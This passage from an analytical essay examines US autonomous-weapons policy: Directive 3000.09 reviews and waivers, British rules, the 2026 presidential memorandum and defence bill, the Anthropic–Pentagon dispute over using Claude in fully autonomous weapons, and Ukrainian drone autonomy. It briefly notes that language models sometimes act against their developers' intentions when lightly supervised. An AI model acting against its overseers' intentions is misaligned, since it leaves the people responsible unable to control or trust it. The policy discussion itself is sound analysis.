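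The drone that hunts rocket launchers shows what the reviews would involve. The directive's glossary states that a particular model of tank or aircraft is not a "specific target group", and the same reasoning applies to a model of launcher. The drone is autonomous because it picks individual launchers from a class. (The glossary does not settle the first section's harder case, the tank formation that scatters.) At the first review, officials would ask whether a commander can set the search area and whether the drone's targeting logic accounts for the risk to fire engines and lorries. They would also check that the test plan includes decoys. At the second, they would look at the test results. If the army later wanted the drone to hunt fuel trucks as well, it might have to repeat both reviews.

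Software updates are harder to handle. Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, explain that armed forces have good reason to retrain a machine-learning model on fresh battlefield data, but testing the result can take longer than producing the next version. Small changes in the data or training can also substantially change a model's behaviour. The directive requires a new senior review only if changes to the algorithms, missions, targets, surroundings or expected countermeasures take the weapon outside its earlier approval. A broadly worded approval would let an army update its drones quickly, but the officials who gave it would have seen test results only for the first version. Later versions still need tests to confirm that critical safety features have not degraded.

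Wood and Hamilton suggest placing legal and operational advisers inside defence companies, so that review happens during development rather than after it. Advisers could then catch a design flaw before the company builds several versions on top of it. The arrangement would be voluntary, however, so a company in a hurry might decline it even when it badly needs the help.

### Exemptions and the waiver

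Four kinds of weapon do not need the senior reviews:

- Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend staffed bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels on operations.
- Autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming.

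The last three exemptions apply only to weapons that target equipment. A Phalanx gun on a crewed warship that shoots down incoming missiles qualifies, but a gun that selected swimmers approaching the hull as targets would not. All four kinds of weapon must still meet the judgment standard and undergo testing and legal review.

The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends heavily on intentions, because it covers weapons "intended to only engage" targets that an operator has selected. It includes missiles that lock on after launch, provided that the crew's tactics make it as likely as possible that only the chosen targets are in view when the seeker switches on. If the crew fired the same missile carelessly, it would select a target from whatever was in view. Commanders need approval to use an exempt weapon outside its exemption, but the safeguard in this case is the crew's discipline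 rather than any feature of the missile.

Programmes also have considerable influence over how their weapons are classified. They must document any finding that a weapon is exempt. They may ask a working group of officials whether it needs review, but the directive does not require them to. An ambitious programme manager therefore has an incentive to describe a borderline drone as semi-autonomous.

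The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior reviews when there is an urgent military need and any of the officials who conduct them requests it. The directive sets no time limit on a waiver and doesn't require the department to announce one. The law of war and the separate testing rules still apply under a waiver, but three senior officials no longer have to confirm that the tests took place and were adequate, even though a programme is most likely to cut tests short in an emergency.

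### Whether "appropriate" means anything

The strongest objection to this position is that almost any arrangement could count as an "appropriate" level of judgment, from approving every shot to activating a weapon and walking away. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks, and found that it kept the basic structure and substance of the 2012 version.

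American officials reply that the vagueness is deliberate. According to Just Security, the US mission to the UN said in 2016 that the right level of judgment depends on a weapon's operating environment. A gun defending a ship may have only seconds to stop a missile, while a drone may search for targets for an hour over inhabited farmland. A single rule for both would either keep the gun from firing in time or give the people under the drone too little protection.

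The reply is convincing against a single rule for all weapons, but it does not justify having no published rules. Aviation regulators demand lower failure rates of airliners than of small private planes, and they publish both standards. The Pentagon could likewise set one standard for guns that defend ships and another for drones that search inhabited land. For each, it could state the largest permitted search area, the tests required and the conditions in which a person must approve an attack. It might have to keep some of those figures secret so that enemies could not exploit them, but it could still publish the principles behind them.

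Precedent can also give a vague standard meaning. Lawyers know roughly what "reasonable care" requires because courts have applied the phrase in thousands of published cases. The Pentagon has no public equivalent. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through the review process or would do so. Just Security knew of no reports that the United States had deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, but also of no official statement that it had not. The process may be rigorous, as CSIS thought, but outsiders cannot verify that or tell whether reviewers have ever rejected a weapon for allowing too little human judgment.

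### Britain and the 2023 declaration

Britain uses similar language. The defence ministry's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. "Context-appropriate" is no more precise than the American "appropriate". A person can be involved by supervising the weapon in real time or by setting its operating parameters beforehand. The second option allows the weapon to attack without human confirmation, much as the American standard does.

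The ministry's more detailed rules are in JSP 936, a 2024 directive on dependable AI. It turns five ethical principles (human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, reducing bias and harm, and reliability) into duties that apply throughout a system's life, and it requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for AI. JSP 936 covers AI across all of British defence, including software that recommends targets or plans missions, which the Pentagon's directive covers only when it is part of a weapon system.

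The United States has also tried to spread this approach abroad. In February 2023 it launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. More than fifty states, including Britain, have since endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. Endorsing states agree to review new capabilities for legality, have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, test systems throughout their life cycles, and keep the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Much of this closely follows the American directive. The declaration is not legally binding and has no inspectors. The first version also included a clause on keeping humans involved in decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the United States dropped it from the version opened for endorsement that November.

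### The update ordered in June 2026

A directive is easier to change than a treaty or statute. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued on 5 June, ordered the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the defence secretary) to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. The stated purpose is to account for rapidly evolving AI and ensure the "deliberate adoption" of systems that respect the chain of command.

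The deadline was 3 September, but in early December the 2023 directive was still the latest version known to be public. Wood and Hamilton, writing almost three weeks after the deadline, still described the two senior reviews as current policy. The department may have finished a revision without releasing it.

The memorandum does not make clear what the new version will contain. It calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and blames earlier administrations for undue bureaucracy, but it also requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It keeps commanders accountable and orders standard methods for testing national security AI within 120 days. "Controllability" means the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which is closer to supervision than to approval of each attack. The memorandum never mentions human judgment over the use of force,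 so a new directive could weaken that standard without contradicting the memorandum.

A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks a rapid update could pose to American troops and their allies. He asked how the department would reduce those risks if the revision sped up fielding, shortened testing, or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. These are the right things to watch, because a faster review might do little harm if officials still saw the same evidence, whereas shorter testing would weaken the main justification for letting a weapon attack without human confirmation.

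The pressure for speed extends beyond this directive. In November Hegseth issued guidance to shorten the approval process for weapons that shoot down drones (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Many such defences could already skip the senior reviews if they protected a staffed base and an operator supervised them.

### The defence bill for 2027

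Congress can put such rules into law so that a defence secretary could not rewrite them alone. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The rules were in the committee's draft of the fiscal 2027 National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill. The draft covered human supervision, a means of stopping a system, records of how systems select targets, and a repository of incidents. It also barred AI from launching nuclear weapons. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* that Senator Mark Kelly, another Arizona Democrat, added a provision to keep human authority over lethal force.

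Some of these rules would go further than the directive, which permits weapons that nobody can halt after launch. A strict duty to supervise and stop a system could rule out weapons like Harpy, or at least their use beyond radio range. A looser duty that accepted preset limits as supervision would change little. The records and the repository might matter more in the long run, because the records would preserve some of the evidence investigators need to assign responsibility, and the repository would let reviewers compare the failures testers predicted with those that occurred in use.

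The nuclear ban would also fill a gap that the June memorandum appears to have opened. That memorandum rescinded President Biden's 2024 national security memorandum on AI and its "associated guidance", which included a framework forbidding agencies to use AI to remove the human from decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. Congress declared in its defence act for fiscal 2025 that AI should not compromise the principle of positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions, but this is a statement of policy, which is weaker than a prohibition.

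The House passed its own bill on 22 July. On 8 December the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text that drew on both bills, and the House committee released what Smith (2026), in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*, called the final version. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that some differences between the chambers remained.

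In its titles on procurement and research, the House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) treats autonomy mainly as something to buy and test. Its sections cover standards for autonomous weapons that shoot down small drones, autonomy requirements for crewless surface vessels, regional test hubs, a repository for testing and evaluation, and an alternative test pathway for selected programmes. No section heading in those two titles refers to human supervision, records of target selection or a repository of incidents. This does not show that negotiators dropped the Senate's rules, because Congress often places department-wide rules on AI in later titles of the bill.

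The bill was not yet law on 8 December, as both chambers still had to pass the same text and send it to the president. The Pentagon must tell the congressional defence committees within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09, under the defence act for fiscal 2024, but it does not need their consent.

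## The case for faster delegation, and the objection that AI is not yet reliable enough

Pentagon leaders and some defence companies want to hand more military tasks to machines, and faster than existing procedures allow. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, supplied the armed forces, but in February 2026 it refused to let them use Claude in fully autonomous weapons because it considered the models too unreliable. The Pentagon responded by excluding the company from its supply chain. Two courts, applying different laws, have since disagreed about whether the Pentagon was entitled to do so.

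### Why delegate more, and sooner

One argument is that rivals will field autonomous weapons whatever the United States does. In a speech at a SpaceX site in Texas, Hegseth said the country had to win a competition for supremacy in technologies including AI, autonomous systems and long-range drones, according to Fox Business's *Hegseth announces push to make US leader in AI*.

Much of the worry is about China's manufacturing capacity. At a 2025 event on Replicator, a Pentagon programme to field thousands of cheap drones, a speaker recalled concluding years earlier that China could out-produce the United States and that better technology would not make up the difference, according to a Brookings (2025) transcript. The Pentagon turned to autonomy and robotics partly for that reason. At a Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) hearing in March, a speaker said China had more than 90 per cent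 of the world market for small non-military drones and that American drones cost 5 to 25 times as much as Chinese ones.

Autonomy reduces the number of people needed to fly drones, though it doesn't make them cheaper to build. An army can fly only as many piloted drones at once as it has pilots, but one person might supervise fifty that fly themselves. This is a better argument for delegating flight than for delegating the choice of targets. The supervisor could still approve or reject each attack, but would struggle to keep up if all fifty drones found targets at once.

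Supporters also argue that large numbers of cheap weapons deter attack. An enemy might hope to destroy a few air bases and large ships in a first strike, but not thousands of scattered drones. Palmer Luckey, a co-founder of Anduril, has made this argument about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. His company would profit from such a policy. According to The Post Millennial, a conservative news site, it makes drones that can go radio-silent and strike targets their software has identified. Such weapons deter an enemy only if the enemy believes they work. A rival's plans are a reason to develop autonomous weapons quickly, but an army gains nothing by copying a weapon that attacks decoys or its own troops.

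The claim that slow approval leads to deaths can refer to two delays. One is the time a person takes to approve an attack, which matters when a missile is seconds away. The other is the time officials take to approve a new weapon. If a better counter-drone gun spends an extra year in trials, soldiers use a worse one for that year. Reviewers can easily overlook this harm because nobody investigates the deaths a delayed weapon would have prevented. But a weapon that enters service too early can also kill the soldiers it is meant to protect, as Patriot did in 2003. Whether a delay in approving a new weapon is worth accepting depends on how often the weapon fails.

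### Arkin's argument that machines may err less

The roboticist Ronald Arkin made the best-known humanitarian case for autonomous weapons in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). He argues that a robot does not have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it has confirmed a target, while a frightened soldier may shoot first. A robot also does not feel anger or want revenge. He describes, too, how people under stress fit new information to what they already expect. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes mistook a climbing Iranian airliner for a diving fighter and shot it down, killing the 290 people on board.

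Arkin compares machines with soldiers as they actually behave, which is often worse than the law requires. He cites a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006, in which about one in ten admitted mistreating non-combatants and fewer than half agreed that non-combatants deserved dignity and respect. As a safeguard, he proposes an "ethical governor", software that checks each planned attack against rules drawn from the law of war and blocks it unless they permit it.

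The governor can only apply its rules to the information it gets from the sensors. If a classifier labels a family's lorry as a troop carrier, the governor may approve the attack, and the robot will carry it out without the hesitation that might have saved the family. A robot's lack of fear removes one cause of error but doesn't help it recognise what it sees. Arkin accepts much of this. He argues that robots could eventually do better than soldiers, and in 2013 he supported a moratorium on such weapons until they met that standard. His argument therefore supports research and comparative trials more than early fielding.

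### How speed became policy in 2026

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth issued *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, a memorandum from the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense. He wrote that "speed wins" in military AI and that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not fully do what people intend. He gave several orders:

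- The newest commercial AI models should reach military users within 30 days of their public release.
- Officials must remove "blockers" to rapid fielding, a category in which he included testing and certification.
- A new Barrier Removal Board, meeting monthly, may waive any requirement that is not in statute.
- Within 180 days, every contract for AI services must allow "any lawful use".

Directive 3000.09 is policy, not statute, so the wording would let the board waive the directive's testing rules, although Hegseth did not say it should. Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for the board, said "speed defines victory in the AI era", according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*.

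The memorandum also launched seven projects. In one, Swarm Forge, elite units and technology companies test new ways of fighting with and against AI. Another, Agent Network, develops AI agents (systems that plan and carry out several steps towards a goal) for work ranging from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", which means carrying out the steps from finding a target to striking it. A general-purpose model like Claude is more likely to be used in an attack through such software than in the seeker that guides a small drone to its target.

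On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, a new headquarters for the military's scattered drone programmes. He had earlier told a House committee that he planned a smaller command within an existing one, according to DefenseScoop. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the new version will have a four-star commander and "service-like authorities". Hegseth said Ukraine had shown the value of a system built to adapt, rather than of any one type of drone. He wants to "fuse procurement with operations" so that troops and engineers can change a weapon together between battles.

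The Autonomous Warfare Command does not exist yet. A transition team called Project Agincourt issued a schedule for it on 30 November, in a memo obtained by Vincent (2026) and reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The Pentagon is to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command is to begin operating by 1 October. It needs legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth could delegate his existing powers if Congress did not act. Support in Congress seems likely, since the Senate committee's draft defence bill also called for a robotics and autonomous systems command.

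The command's approved mission is to build and sustain cheap uncrewed forces and win "the cost exchange", which means destroying things that cost the enemy more than the drones cost the United States. The command brings the buyers and users of autonomous weapons closer together, so independent testers will matter more. Yet the Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut funding for its operational test office by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. The command doesn't change the rules on when a weapon may attack without confirmation, and remote pilots might fly many of its drones.

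### What Anthropic objects to

Anthropic does not oppose military AI or, in principle, autonomous weapons. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), the company's chief executive called partially autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine "vital to the defense of democracy" and wrote that fully autonomous ones might also prove critical. He objected that today's "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose ones, are not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, and that the necessary guardrails don't exist. He said Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon improve the reliability of these systems, but that the Pentagon had not accepted.

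Amodei objected to mass surveillance of Americans for a different reason, that it is incompatible with democratic values. A more accurate model would therefore not satisfy him and might make the surveillance worse.

The objection to autonomous weapons is therefore mainly, but not entirely, about present reliability. Amodei wrote that fully autonomous weapons without proper oversight could not be relied on to exercise the judgment that professional troops do. Better target recognition alone would not meet that concern. In a January essay that covered both surveillance and autonomous weapons, he called for "bright red lines" against abuses of AI within democracies. Anthropic also told the Pentagon that removing its limits would contradict its "deeply held values". In an email to Michael that month, however, Amodei gave a technical reason for the limits, writing that they came from Anthropic's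 knowledge of how its models behave and fail.

Claude is a large language model, which learns patterns from large amounts of text and can take actions when people connect it to other software. Such models sometimes act against their developers' intentions, and the risk grows when they work with little supervision. That supports caution, but Amodei's statement includes no error rates or test results, so readers must take his judgment about weapons largely on trust.

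The objection also does not apply to most existing autonomous weapons. Harpy, for example, matches radar signals without a language model. Anthropic also did not object to software that helps people choose targets. In June a Bloomberg interviewer asked Amodei about a US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which Amnesty International says killed 156 people. He said Anthropic did not know whether Claude was involved, but that such a use would not have violated the company's red lines. A model's mistakes can contribute to a wrongful attack even when a person makes the final decision, so Anthropic's line depends on that person catching them.

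### From the contract demand to the end of use

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. They had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Despite these prohibitions, the Pentagon gave the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

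In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Relations worsened after an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael took this as a sign that Anthropic might disable its software. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

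Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. Amodei pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to label Anthropic a danger to national security while treating Claude as essential to it.

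Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, called the demand "a simple, common-sense request" that would keep Anthropic from jeopardising operations, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. When Amodei refused on 26 February, Michael called him "a liar" with a "God complex" who wanted to control the military himself, according to Fortune (2026).

On the day of the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then barred military contractors from doing any business with the company and formally designated it a supply chain risk on 3 March. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about a revised contract, writing that the two sides were "very close here". The Pentagon still ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March.

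| | Federal court in California | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A procurement law from 2010 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct counts as a risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product to deny its function |
| Did the government punish Anthropic for its views? | Yes | No, it excluded the company for refusing a contract term |
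| Result | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon by 2 to 1, 25 September 2026 |

The courts also disagreed about how much control Anthropic has over Claude. Michael had warned that the company could disable or alter the model during an operation. In California, Judge Rita Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test every new version before approving it for use. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in Washington, replied that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon cannot rely on models "trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

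Katsas has a point about future versions, and Hegseth's 30-day rule makes it more important, because the Pentagon will keep depending on new models it has had little time to examine. But that concern applies to every supplier. The government conceded in California that Claude is technically no riskier than any other "black box" model, so the only difference left was its distrust of Anthropic.

By early October the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products, including the Claude models in Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting and intelligence platform. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States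 Department of War* lists the case as still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Anthropic has kept some government work. Lin blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). In April, while both cases were under way, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model the company offered for cyber defence.

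### What other AI companies accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors and that none of them had ever raised such concerns. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform, which gives military staff access to commercial models, began with Google's Gemini and later added OpenAI's ChatGPT. xAI reportedly accepted use for all lawful purposes on classified networks before Anthropic's deadline. The 180-day deadline in Hegseth's January order passed in early July, so every new AI contract should now include language allowing use for all lawful purposes.

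OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. OpenAI says the Pentagon may use its models for all lawful purposes, but not to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The models run only in the cloud, OpenAI keeps its own safety software in place, and OpenAI staff with security clearances are involved. Amodei dismissed these safeguards as "safety theater" in a leaked message to employees.

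He was right about the clause on weapons, which depends on rules that the Pentagon can change. Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to control each attack, so the clause forbids little that the directive allows. If the Pentagon loosens the directive, as NSPM-11 gives it an opportunity to do, the contractual limit will loosen too. The restriction to the cloud has more effect because it keeps OpenAI's models off drones that must work without a connection, though it does not keep them out of software that assigns targets to drones over a network.

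### Who should judge whether the AI is reliable

Anthropic and the Pentagon disagree less about the facts than their language suggests. Parnell said in February that the department did not want AI weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. This is a weaker commitment than Anthropic's refusal, because "human involvement" could mean only that a person sets a search area before launch. Still, neither side publicly proposed putting Claude in charge of such a weapon soon, and their dispute was over who could rule it out.

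The Pentagon's position is that an elected president's officials answer to voters for how the country fights, while a company's managers do not. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration, adds a practical argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. A vendor that can withhold technology or attach conditions to it creates a risk in wartime even if it means no harm. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders suggested in December 2025 that the Pentagon could call the company for permission if it needed an exception. No commander should have to do that during a battle, and if Anthropic insisted on this arrangement, the Pentagon was right to reject it.

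The argument is less persuasive against a company that declines to sell a product for a particular use. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, and offered to help it switch. A refusal is a veto only if no other company can do the work, and several were willing. A buyer who dislikes the terms usually buys elsewhere, but Hegseth went much further and tried to cut Anthropic off from every company that works with the military.

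Punishing a supplier for its restrictions may also make weapons less safe. Developers know things about a model's training and failures that a customer's own tests may not reveal. In her dissent in Washington, Judge Karen Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. A company in that position has less reason to tell the customer that its model is unfit for a task.

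However, Anthropic's knowledge of Claude doesn't qualify it to decide alone. The Pentagon knows more about the missions, the enemy and how well its own soldiers perform the same tasks, and Arkin's argument requires comparing the machine's performance with theirs. Trials that compared a model's wrong attacks with those of human crews in the same conditions could resolve much of the factual dispute, provided that the testers were independent of both the vendor and the officials who want to field the weapon quickly.

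Such trials would not settle how many wrong attacks are acceptable. That is a public decision, but "any lawful use" leaves most of it to the Pentagon, because the law of war sets no maximum error rate and the department writes its own directive. If Congress, which is also elected, passes the Senate committee's rules on supervision and testing, those rules will become part of what "lawful" means in every AI contract, including contracts with companies that asked for no limits.

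## Whether combat leaves time and a radio link for a human decision

Supporters of faster delegation often argue that combat makes human confirmation impossible, either because attacks come too fast or because jamming cuts the radio link to the operator. These are separate problems. An air-defence gun's crew can sit beside it and control it by cable, so jamming need not stop them from approving a shot, but they may have only seconds to decide. When the target is a distant refinery, planners have days to choose it but may lose contact with the drone before it arrives.

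### How many targets one operator can confirm

Suppose small drones attack a base at 150 km/h, or about 42 metres a second. If the base's sensors detect them 2 km away, they arrive in 48 seconds. An operator who needs 10 seconds to look at each target and approve a shot can confirm four in that time. Thirty drones arriving together would require eight operators, who would also have to avoid working on the same targets. Changing one assumption at a time gives very different results:

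| Assumption | Time available | Confirmations per operator | Operators needed for 30 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 48 seconds | 4 | 8 |
| Sensors detect the drones at 5 km | 120 seconds | 12 | 3 |
| Sensors detect the drones at 10 km | 240 seconds | 24 | 2 |
| The crew must approve each shot before the drones are within 500 m | 36 seconds | 3 | 10 |
| Each decision takes 20 seconds | 48 seconds | 2 | 15 |
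| The operator approves groups of ten | 48 seconds | 4 groups | 1 |

The 10 seconds is an assumption, and doubling it nearly doubles the number of operators needed. Earlier detection helps a lot, but a small drone flying low behind trees may not be visible at 5 km. Approving drones in groups helps most. The operator still confirms a particular formation, but a friendly drone that strayed into it would probably be shot down with the rest.

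Removing the operator also helps only if the weapons can destroy drones quickly enough. A gun that takes five seconds to destroy each drone can stop at most nine in 48 seconds, whether or not a person approves the shots.

Missiles leave much less time. One that flies at 300 metres a second covers the last 2 km in under seven seconds, less than the assumed time for one confirmation. A ship's radar might detect it 20 km away, giving the crew 67 seconds, or 22 seconds if the missile were three times as fast. Against several such missiles, the crew has to decide earlier, by switching the gun to automatic when it expects an attack.

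### How jamming cuts the link

The pilot of a small attack drone usually steers it by radio while watching video from its camera. A jammer broadcasts powerful signals on the same frequencies and drowns out the pilot's. Kateryna Bondar's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published by CSIS, describes two Russian methods. Portable jammers protect valuable equipment within 200 to 300 metres, so a drone loses contact just before it hits. Larger jammers with their own generators cover much wider areas. Ukraine's jamming often disrupts its own drones too, and hills or buildings can also block the signal.

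An army that loses radio links has alternatives to letting drones choose their own targets. It can control a drone through a fibre-optic cable, which radio jammers do not affect, though the cable's weight reduces the drone's payload and endurance. It can also use radios that switch frequencies. In 2024 the V-BAT, an American reconnaissance drone, passed a test in Ukraine against seven jammers at once. It then flew about 95 km into contested territory and sent back the position of an air-defence battery, which a rocket strike hit. Bondar's account of this draws on discussions with the V-BAT's maker, Shield AI. The V-BAT is also much larger and more expensive than the drones that armies use up by the thousand, so its success does not show that a cheap drone could keep its link.

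### How terminal guidance finishes an attack

*Terminal guidance* steers a drone through the last part of its flight to a target that a person has chosen. With the VGI-9, a system widely used in Ukraine, the pilot flies towards the target area while the screen shows how badly jamming is affecting the signal. If the drone meets a jammer, a cruise mode holds its height, speed and direction until it leaves the jammer's range. Once the pilot finds a target on the video and locks on, software steers the drone into the selected point, although the pilot can still adjust the aim if the link works.

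According to Bondar, Ukrainian drones with automatic target recognition can lock on from about 1 km away in combat, and from 2 km in the best conditions. That is well outside a 300-metre jamming bubble, so a person can make the decision before the link fails. But it may be impossible to reverse that decision afterwards. A drone at 100 km/h takes 36 seconds to cover the last kilometre, and if a bus pulls up beside the target during that time, a pilot without a link cannot call off the attack.

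Russia's Molniya, a cheap drone made of foam and plywood, follows a moving object that stands out from its background but does not classify it, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*. If the drone switched from following an army truck to following a passing car, it could not detect the error.

More capable software brings terminal guidance close to full autonomy. The Ukrainian company ZIR makes a module the size of a bar of soap that detects and labels tanks, infantry and civilian cars, among other things. The company wants drones carrying the module to search a set zone and attack what they find there, all without communications.

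### What the hit rates show

Bondar reports that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of Ukrainian drone attacks from about 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. Several people from different military units and companies told CSIS that these figures were correct. The figures are informed estimates rather than trial results, and some of the people who confirmed them work for companies that sell such systems.

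The size of the improvement also depends on the pilot. Operators at the front said that missions with small, cheap drones usually succeed 10 to 15 per cent of the time, but that highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50 per cent. Guidance that succeeds three times in four would therefore succeed about five times as often as an average pilot, but only about twice as often as a skilled one. The comparison could also mislead if units keep their better drones for particular kinds of target. Success is loosely defined too, since the drone only has to strike within a "reasonable radius", which may disable a tank without destroying it. The study's claim that one or two guided drones can do the work of eight or nine is not separate evidence, because it roughly follows from the percentages.

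Even if the figures are right, they measure whether a drone reaches its target. They don't show how often software would choose the right target. In most of these attacks a pilot had chosen it, so the best-supported benefit of autonomy in Ukraine comes from a technique compatible with human confirmation. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a programmer with Ukraine's National Guard described the current technology as "task-level autonomy", meaning functions such as tracking and terminal guidance.

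Terminal guidance has also spread further than full autonomy. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, when it built nearly two million drones of all kinds. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2 drones in September 2025, and CSIS reports that every mass-produced version of the Molniya has basic AI functions as standard.

### The claim about Chasiv Yar

In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, told New Scientist that two years earlier ten drones had hunted and killed Russian soldiers on their own. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the trial near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut, around mid-2024. The drones flew to the front line and entered a "Terminator mode", in which they were to attack any target they found in a set area. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed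 Russian Soldiers* reports that they sent back no video and had no other link to an operator.

So nobody watched the attacks. InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026) reports that piloted drones flew over afterwards and found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers. This is weak evidence that the ten drones killed them, because artillery or piloted drones might have done so in such a contested area.

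The claim also comes only from Kokhanovskyy, who has a commercial interest in the technology. Kyiv has not confirmed the trial, and his company has not repeated it. A Ukrainian commander said his pilots use only semi-autonomous systems, in which people make the key decisions. Ukraine's rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage of an attack, and Kokhanovskyy wants to change them.

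If the trial happened as he describes, it shows that an army could let drones choose human targets, but not that it had to. Piloted drones inspected the area afterwards, so some kind of link worked there at least part of the time. The trial also does not show that the autonomous drones were better than pilots. Two deaths from ten drones would be a modest result, although no public account lists what else they hit.

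Kokhanovskyy is now developing a battery of 64 interceptor drones that still needs a person at the last step, according to Small Wars Journal. At 10 seconds per target, one operator would need more than ten minutes to approve 64 interceptions, so a battery facing a mass attack would need more operators or a way to approve interceptions in groups.

### Russian drones without a radio

The Russian V2U drones that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 contained modems for mobile-phone networks, but those from October and November had no modem or other means of external communication, so a person could not have approved their targets after launch. The missing modem does not prove that the V2U picks its own targets, because it might fly to one that its crew stored before launch. For evidence that it does pick its own, CSIS relies on Ukrainian analysis of the onboard computer and software, and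 on reports of how the drones behave.

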